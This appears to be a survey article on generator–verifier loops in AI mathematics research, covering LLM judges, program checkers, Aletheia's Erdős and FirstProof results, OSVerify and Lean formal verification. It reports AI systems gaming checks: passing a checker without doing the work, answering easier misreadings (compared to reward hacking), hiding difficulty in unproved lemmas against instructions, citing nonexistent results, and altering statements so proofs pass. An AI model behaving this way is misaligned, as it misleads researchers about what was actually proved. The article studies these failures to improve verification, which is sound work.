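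Other studies also find that models share errors, but they disagree on how much the choice of developer matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models share errors even with another kind of judge, built for making decisions. Ambiguous instructions and disagreement among the human raters may explain some of this overlap.

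By contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found little overlap between the errors that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made when checking work by AI agents. The average overlap was 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Some models added requirements that were not in the instructions, while others accepted partial evidence as enough. But a low overlap does not prove that the models' errors are independent. If overlap means the shared errors as a fraction of all the errors that either model made, two independent checkers that each err 20% of the time would overlap by 11%. At an error rate of 30%, they would overlap by 18%. Still, an overlap near 20% means that a second model often disagrees where the first one is wrong, and a loop can check again when the two disagree.

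The most direct evidence on solving and checking reasoning problems comes from Lu and colleagues' study of 37 models. They measured how similar two models' solutions were by comparing numerical representations of the texts. The more similar the solutions, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong answers. Training models to reason strengthened this effect, making them more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family and more useful for checking solutions from other families. A developer whose best model is the generator may therefore benefit from using a somewhat weaker model from another family as the verifier.

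The same model can also help as a verifier if it works from different information. In *VeriHarness* (2026), the verifier can compare several attempts and investigate where they disagree, examine one claim at a time, or look up a source and redo a calculation. It can also follow a checklist drawn from past failures, which may include a requirement that every attempt missed. Dang and colleagues' method applies the same principle by giving a fresh call the doubtful claim without the argument that made it look plausible.

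### Checks that run as programs

Using a program instead of a model as the verifier removes the randomness from checking, but not all the mistakes. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built 23 software tasks and wrote a hidden checking program for each. They found 28 defects in their own checks, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. In all but one case, they had at first blamed the model.

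In one false acceptance, the task was to write a fluid-flow simulator, but a 134-line program that simulated nothing could pass. The program evaluated formulas printed in the task description and reported an error of zero, and the checker took that number from the output without recalculating it. Liu and colleagues now recommend that a checker compute such figures itself from the submitted files. They also treat it as a warning that the checker may be at fault when it rejects several independently written solutions that reach the same result. This test is much better at exposing false rejections than false acceptances, because nobody has a reason to examine a wrong solution that passes. The true number of false acceptances may therefore be higher than two.

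## The loop on research mathematics, with informal and formal verifiers

Competition problems have solutions that the graders already know. A research problem may be beyond known methods or ambiguously worded, and its proof may run to hundreds of pages and rely on results scattered through the literature. A verifier must therefore check that the logic is sound, that the cited theorems exist and apply, and that the proof answers the intended question.

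### Aletheia: checking without the train of thought

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that runs the whole loop in ordinary language. Its generator, verifier and corrector are all built from calls to a Gemini base model.

A reasoning model writes out long working before its final answer. Feng and colleagues noticed that when they separated the final answer from this working and prompted the model suitably, it could recognise flaws it had overlooked. They suggest that training may have rewarded the model for guessing or bluffing when it had no solution, or that the working may mislead the model, because a long text arguing for a conclusion makes that conclusion a more probable continuation even if it is wrong. They did not establish which explanation is right, but they found that a separate verification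 step worked in practice.

They compared Aletheia with Gemini Deep Think running on the same base model. Deep Think explores several ideas in parallel, so the comparison is between two ways of using computation, not between a loop and a single call. The table combines their figures with approximate values from a chart in Luong and Mirrokni's *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (2026). FutureMath Basic is an internal Google test of doctoral-level exercises.

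| Test | Deep Think's best score | Aletheia's score | Problems Aletheia answered | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench, 30 hardest problems | about 90% | 93% | 29 of 30 | 96% |
| FutureMath Basic | about 38% | about 46% | under 60% | over 82% |

Aletheia uses a different amount of computation on each problem, so its budget only roughly matches Deep Think's, but it beat Deep Think even when Deep Think used more. The systems may differ more in what they do when they fail. Aletheia returned no solution for more than 40% of the doctoral exercises, and most of the solutions it did return were right.

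### The 700 Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In December 2025, the Google team ran Aletheia on all 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Mathematicians graded everything Aletheia returned.

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Candidate solutions returned | 212 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
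| Clearly gradable | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Technically correct, but for a reading that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 |

Of the gradable candidates, 31.5% were correct proofs, but only 6.5% were correct and answered the intended question. On about one problem in five, the loop ended with a fundamentally flawed proof that its verifier had approved. These figures don't give the verifier's error rate on a single path, because the mathematicians graded only what the loop returned, and the verifier may have rejected many earlier attempts at each problem.

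The verifier was still useful as a filter, because it cut the number of candidates to read from 700 to 212. But the mathematicians had to read about 16 candidates for every one that answered the intended question. Most of the mathematicians were not specialists in the relevant area, so they first narrowed the pool quickly, and a smaller group of experts then checked what remained.

For five of the 13 problems, Aletheia found a solution already in the literature. For four more, it found its own proof, but people later discovered that someone had already published a solution. The other four results seemed to be new, though two of them settled only one part of a problem with several parts. Google's experts judged that none of the four was worth a research paper by itself, but one, on problem 1051, later grew into a paper after people and models generalised it. *From Solvers to Research* (2026),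 a survey of the field, warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include literature searches and some of the 700 problems were not really open.

Feng and colleagues also gave the 13 problems to Deep Think, with the same base model as Aletheia. It solved eight, using about twice as much computation per problem as Aletheia. The comparison probably overstates Aletheia's advantage, because the researchers chose problems that Aletheia had already solved, and a second run of Aletheia might not have solved all 13 either. Deep Think also essentially reproduced Aletheia's contributions to three of five research papers. One of the two papers where it failed was about eigenweights, a family of constants in arithmetic geometry. Aletheia had supplied all the mathematics for that paper without human help.

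### Correct proofs of the wrong question

The 50 misread problems are a different kind of failure from a false step. Problem 12, for example, asks about an infinite set of positive whole numbers in which no element divides the sum of two larger ones, with the further condition that the set must not be too sparse. Suppose a solver overlooked the word "infinite" and the condition on sparseness. A set with a single element would then qualify, because it has no larger elements to add. The proof would take one line and every step would be valid. (This misreading is invented, and other systems have since settled parts of the real problem.)

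Feng and colleagues report that when a question is ambiguous, the model tends to choose the interpretation that is easiest to answer, even when an expert would immediately see that it isn't the intended one. They compare this to reward hacking. The loop may strengthen this tendency, because most attempts at the harder, intended question fail, while an answer to the easier question passes if the verifier adopts the proof's interpretation.

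In its next test, the Google team added a final check whose prompt asked the model to analyze the problem independently, including possible edge cases, before evaluating the proof. The check still approved a solution based on a misreading of the problem.

### FirstProof, and the value of returning nothing

That test was FirstProof, a set of ten questions that Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published in *First Proof* on 5 February 2026, with the solutions due eight days later. The questions had come up in their own research, and they had solved them but not published the proofs. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia once on each of two base models and asked at least two mathematicians to judge each solution.

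| Problem | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 9 and 10 | correct | correct |
| 5 | correct | misread the question |
| 7 | critically flawed | correct |
| 8 | inadequate | correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 1, 3, 4 and 6 | nothing returned | nothing returned |

The system solved six of the ten problems when the team used its own expertise to choose the better solution from the two runs. A single run solved four or five. The experts judged nine of the 12 returned solutions correct, a precision of 75%.

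Problem 7 shows how a wrong acceptance can mislead a researcher. It had appeared as an open problem in a book, and Aletheia used about ten times more computation on it than the team had seen before, partly because it needed more rounds to produce a proof that the verifier accepted. Run B's proof was right. Run A's proof assumed that the Euler characteristic of a two-fold cover is always twice that of the original space, which holds only under finiteness conditions that the proof never established. Both Aletheia's verifier and the final check accepted the argument, though the final check asked for repairs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* describes the error as highly concealed and reports that GPT-5.4 had difficulty constructing a precise disproof. A researcher with both proofs would have had to find this error to know which one to trust.

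The disagreement over problem 8 was about standards. None of the seven experts identified an error, but most found parts of two steps vague. They differed on whether the vagueness called for a minor revision or meant that an argument was missing, a distinction that an accept-or-reject verdict cannot record.

On the four problems it did not answer, Aletheia either reported that it had found no solution or ran out of time. An internal OpenAI model solved two of them, problems 4 and 6, with some human guidance, and researchers at the software company Cursor produced a solution to problem 6 without such guidance. Abstaining may therefore have reduced the number of problems Aletheia solved, and it did not mean that a problem was beyond the AI systems available at the time. Feng and colleagues suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer answers because they have limited time to check proofs.

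The 6.5% precision on the Erdős problems and the 75% on FirstProof come from different systems and different kinds of problems, so the difference between them does not measure progress. The Erdős run used a base model from November 2025 that the team calls substantially weaker than the January 2026 model behind Run B. Run A used a February model, and the surrounding program had also improved since the Erdős run. The FirstProof questions had known proofs of moderate length, whereas nobody knew whether most of the Erdős problems had accessible solutions.

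*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) turned the experiment into a formal benchmark and graded four systems, including ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that seven of the benchmark's ten problems received at least one passing grade.

### Longer proofs need stricter informal verifiers

An informal verifier has many chances to make a mistake when it checks a long proof. Liu describes Danus, a system that splits a problem among several copies of the Rethlas generator. Each copy submits small statements with proofs to a verifier with a fresh context, and the system stores the accepted statements as facts that the other copies can use. On one problem about matroids, which are structures that generalise linear independence, Danus stored 3,157 facts over about five days, and the main theorem relied on 499 of them.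 Three runs of Rethlas alone had produced draft proofs, but its verifier accepted none of them.

If 1% of the accepted facts were wrong, independently of one another, the chance that all 499 were right would be 0.99⁴⁹⁹, or about 0.7%. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance would be 61%. Danus limits the damage by recording which facts depend on which, so that withdrawing a wrong fact also withdraws everything built on it, but this can happen only after someone or something notices the error.

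Liu and his collaborators built OSVerify for this purpose. It divides checking between a proposer and a validator. The proposer breaks the proof into parts and lists every error it suspects. The validator then examines each suspected error in a separate call and labels it as not real, minor or substantial. The validator resembles DeepSeek's meta-verifier, except that it runs when the system checks a new proof, not only during training.

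The table shows the share of invalid proofs that three methods rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. All three methods used gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers chose because it was weak relative to the problems.

| Method | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | FirstProof problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 judgements | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
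| OSVerify with a validator trained by RL | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

OSVerify did much better than voting, but on the research-level proofs even the trained version accepted more than a third of the invalid ones. A stronger model should do better. In one case, twelve rounds of checking by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for over 55 years. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found one and suggested repairs. Liu helped develop the system and selected this example, so it shows that the design can catch errors that repeated reviews miss, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

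Citations are another weak point. Feng and colleagues found that training their model to search the web greatly reduced invented references, but the model still cited real papers for results they don't contain. Rethlas requires the generator to quote in full each theorem it cites. In one case the theorem was in a copyrighted book, so the generator instead cited a freely available survey whose version left out the part the proof needed. Liu counts this as a small mistake in an otherwise correct proof, but the loop did not catch it.

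### A proof checker as the verifier

A proof checker removes most of this uncertainty about the proof itself. In Lean, the most widely used one in this work, a person or a model writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks every inference. The coat problem's correct answer takes one line:

```
theorem coat : (80 : ℚ) * (5/4) * (4/5) = 80 := by norm_num
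```

The part before `:=` states that 80, raised by a quarter and then cut by a fifth, is 80. The symbol ℚ makes Lean use exact fractions. The rest is the proof, which here is a single tactic, or proof command, for arithmetic. Lean runs tactics one at a time and keeps a list of goals, the statements that still need proof. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

When a tactic fails, Lean reports where it failed and which goals are open. If a model tried to justify path B's last step formally, it would have to show that 100 minus 20% of 80 equals 80% of 100, which reduces to 84 = 80. The corrector would receive that impossible goal and its location.

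When a tactic fails, the error message may not show whether the step is false or the tactic was too weak to prove it, and it doesn't suggest a better idea. Lean accepts a placeholder, `sorry`, that closes a goal without proving it, so a model can write an outline, check that the theorem follows if the unproved steps are true, and fill the gaps later. The final proof must contain no placeholders.

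*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes Aria, a system that uses Coq, another proof checker. A prover writes the first attempt at proving a lemma. If Coq rejects it, a separate fixer acts as the corrector. It receives the error message and the unproved goal, then revises the proof until Coq accepts it or the attempts run out. Over about 16 days, Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of a software verification framework without human help.

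### Formal proof search on open problems

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (May 2026) reported the first large test of this loop on open problems. They built several agents on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the basic agent, the model edits a Lean file, Lean checks it, and the model uses any error message to guide its next edit. If a session ends with gaps in the proof, the model notes in the file what it has learned, and the next session starts from there. The model is thus both generator and corrector, and Lean is the verifier.

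The full agent adds AlphaProof, a system trained with RL to write Lean proofs, and a shared collection of unfinished proofs. AlphaProof tries to fill individual gaps. It can also prove that a gap's statement is false, so the model can abandon that step. Lean can't rank the unfinished proofs because it only determines whether a proof is complete, so a cheaper language model compares them for plausibility, clarity and novelty. This reintroduces a fallible judge, but only to decide which attempts to continue, so its mistakes waste search time without letting false proofs through.

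The full agent solved 9 of 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per solved problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran the simpler agents on the nine Erdős statements. The basic agent solved all nine. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest problems, but cost about twice as much on most of the others. Neither AlphaProof by itself nor the basic agent with smaller Gemini models solved any. Most of the ability therefore seems to have come from the language model and Lean's feedback. The comparison covers only statements that the full agent had already solved, so it can't show whether the basic agent would have solved any of the others among the 353.

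On many problems it failed to solve, the agent moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and left that lemma unproved. It did this even when told not to. In other failed attempts, it left a lemma unproved, claiming it was a known result from the literature, but the researchers found that no such result existed. Both kinds of proof were visibly incomplete in Lean, but an informal verifier might have accepted them.

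Newer models have since done better with simple loops. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested language models on the same 492 conjectures, giving them a basic set of tools, including Lean, and a spending limit of $50 per conjecture. Adamczewski (2026) reports in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* that the best model settled 147 of them, or 30%. The counts are not fully comparable, because Tsoukalas and colleagues counted only conjectures that a manual review had found correctly translated and previously unproven.

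Harder problems remain mostly out of reach at this price. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal, and gave five models one attempt each at every conjecture, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra settled two and the other models none. Further attempts with larger budgets and different settings brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five, including a disproof of a conjecture Erdős made in 1931. Together, those five cost more than $220,000 in computation. Some of the failures may be due to the extra work of formal proof, since a model that finds a correct argument may first have to prove standard results that Lean's library lacks.

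### What the checker leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement. *SemantEq* (2026) points out that Lean's kernel does not check that this statement correctly expresses the original problem. In the coat problem, a translator could make path B's mistake and define the final price as 100 minus 20% of 80. Lean would then accept a proof that the coat costs 84 euros.

This happened in the May 2026 study, where the full agent found proofs for problems 125 and 741 that relied on one technical meaning of "density". The researchers changed the formal statements to use the meanings they thought were intended, and the agent solved the corrected versions too. The agent also settled a problem from a well-known list by the mathematician Ben Green, but for real-valued functions. Green said he had meant complex-valued functions, and the agent later disproved that version after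 numerical experiments suggested a counterexample. All nine Lean proofs of Erdős results were valid, but Adamczewski and Bloom reviewed the results and found that they belonged to seven problems, of which four were unambiguously resolved. Of the other three, one depended on how "density" is read, one had a part still open, and for one the agent had proved only a variant.

In October and November 2026, researchers measured the accuracy of translation into Lean. *Paper2Lean* (2026) translated 20 research papers in full, and four experts compared the formal statements with the originals. They found 473 of 494 statements faithful, or 95.7%. Lean had accepted complete proofs of the other 21, which came from seven papers. The system could change a statement while trying to prove it, and narrowing a claim can make the proof succeed.

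*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) automatically detects some mistranslations into Lean. If a problem has only one answer but Lean accepts proofs for two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. Lean accepted a proof of at least one answer for 46% of the statements tested, and of two answers for 5.4%. At least 12% of the statements that had a valid proof were therefore mistranslated. For translations by GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, an initial check found two provable answers on 1.8% of problems. The method misses any mistranslation that has only one provable answer, but it can be more reliable than asking a model. Two language-model judges both rated 17 of the 225 flagged statements as faithful, and both reversed those verdicts on all 17 when they were told that two answers had passed.

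Errors are especially likely to be lost when a proof is translated into Lean. In *LeanSide* (2026), a system translated students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged that it had unfaithfully translated about 2% of the correct steps (18 of 1,038) and about 19% of the incorrect ones (22 of 117). One common cause was the correction loop. When a student's mistake stopped the Lean version from compiling, the system used the error message to repair it, although it had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning. In path B, such a repair could change "20% of 80" to "20% of 100", and Lean would then confirm a step that is not in the path.

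Even a low rate of mistranslation can matter on open problems, because a mistranslated problem is often easier than the original. Suppose 40 of 1,000 open problems are mistranslated, and a system can prove 30% of those but only 2% of the other 960. It would return 12 proofs of wrong statements and about 19 of right ones, so nearly two in five proofs would not address the original problem. The precision formula applies here too, with translation errors in place of verifier errors.

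People can catch a mismatch between the formal statement and the original problem more easily than a hidden error in a long proof, since they need to read only the statement and its definitions. Tsoukalas and colleagues had experts compare the statement with the original after each Erdős result. For the OEIS conjectures, which Gemini had translated, the agent first had to prove that the formal definition gave the correct opening terms of the sequence. The statement also has to stay fixed while the model works. Adamczewski and Bloom used a checker that compares the submitted theorem with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel.

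The two kinds of verifier can also work in sequence, with an informal loop finding the proof and a formal one confirming it. *LeanMarathon* (2026) translated the paper that developed from Aletheia's solution to problem 1051 and proved its main theorems in 8,513 lines of Lean. It started from a separate file of target statements, so a reader can compare the statements with the paper without following the proof.

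### The famous results of late 2026

Liu lists the year's main AI-assisted results and records how people or programs checked the finished proofs, but gives little detail about the loops that produced them.

| Result | Month | Check on the finished proof |
|---|---|---|
| Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture (OpenAI) | May | nine mathematicians verified and explained it |
| Ten open problems in mathematics and computer science (OpenAI) | August | a Lean proof of each |
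| Blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force (OpenAI) | September | about 230,000 lines of Lean |
| 722 manuscripts on open problems (OpenAI) | October | about half unverified at release |
| The Riemann hypothesis (Levent Alpöge with Claude) | November | about 17 million lines of Lean |
| Blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force (Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge) | November | about 600,000 lines of Lean |

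The September result is the best documented. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the agents reached their solution about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* adds that an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra had done the search. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages. Formal verification of the complete proof therefore followed the search, but these figures don't show how the agents judged one another's partial results.

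Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. The argument that followed was largely about what the result meant, including two questions that a proof checker can't settle. The Next Web asked whether a blowup under an outside force meets the terms of the Millennium Prize, and Liu notes a dispute over whether the formal statement faithfully captures the informal one.

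The October manuscripts had no formal check. Within days of their release, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems, and that the company's internal review had missed them all. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision.
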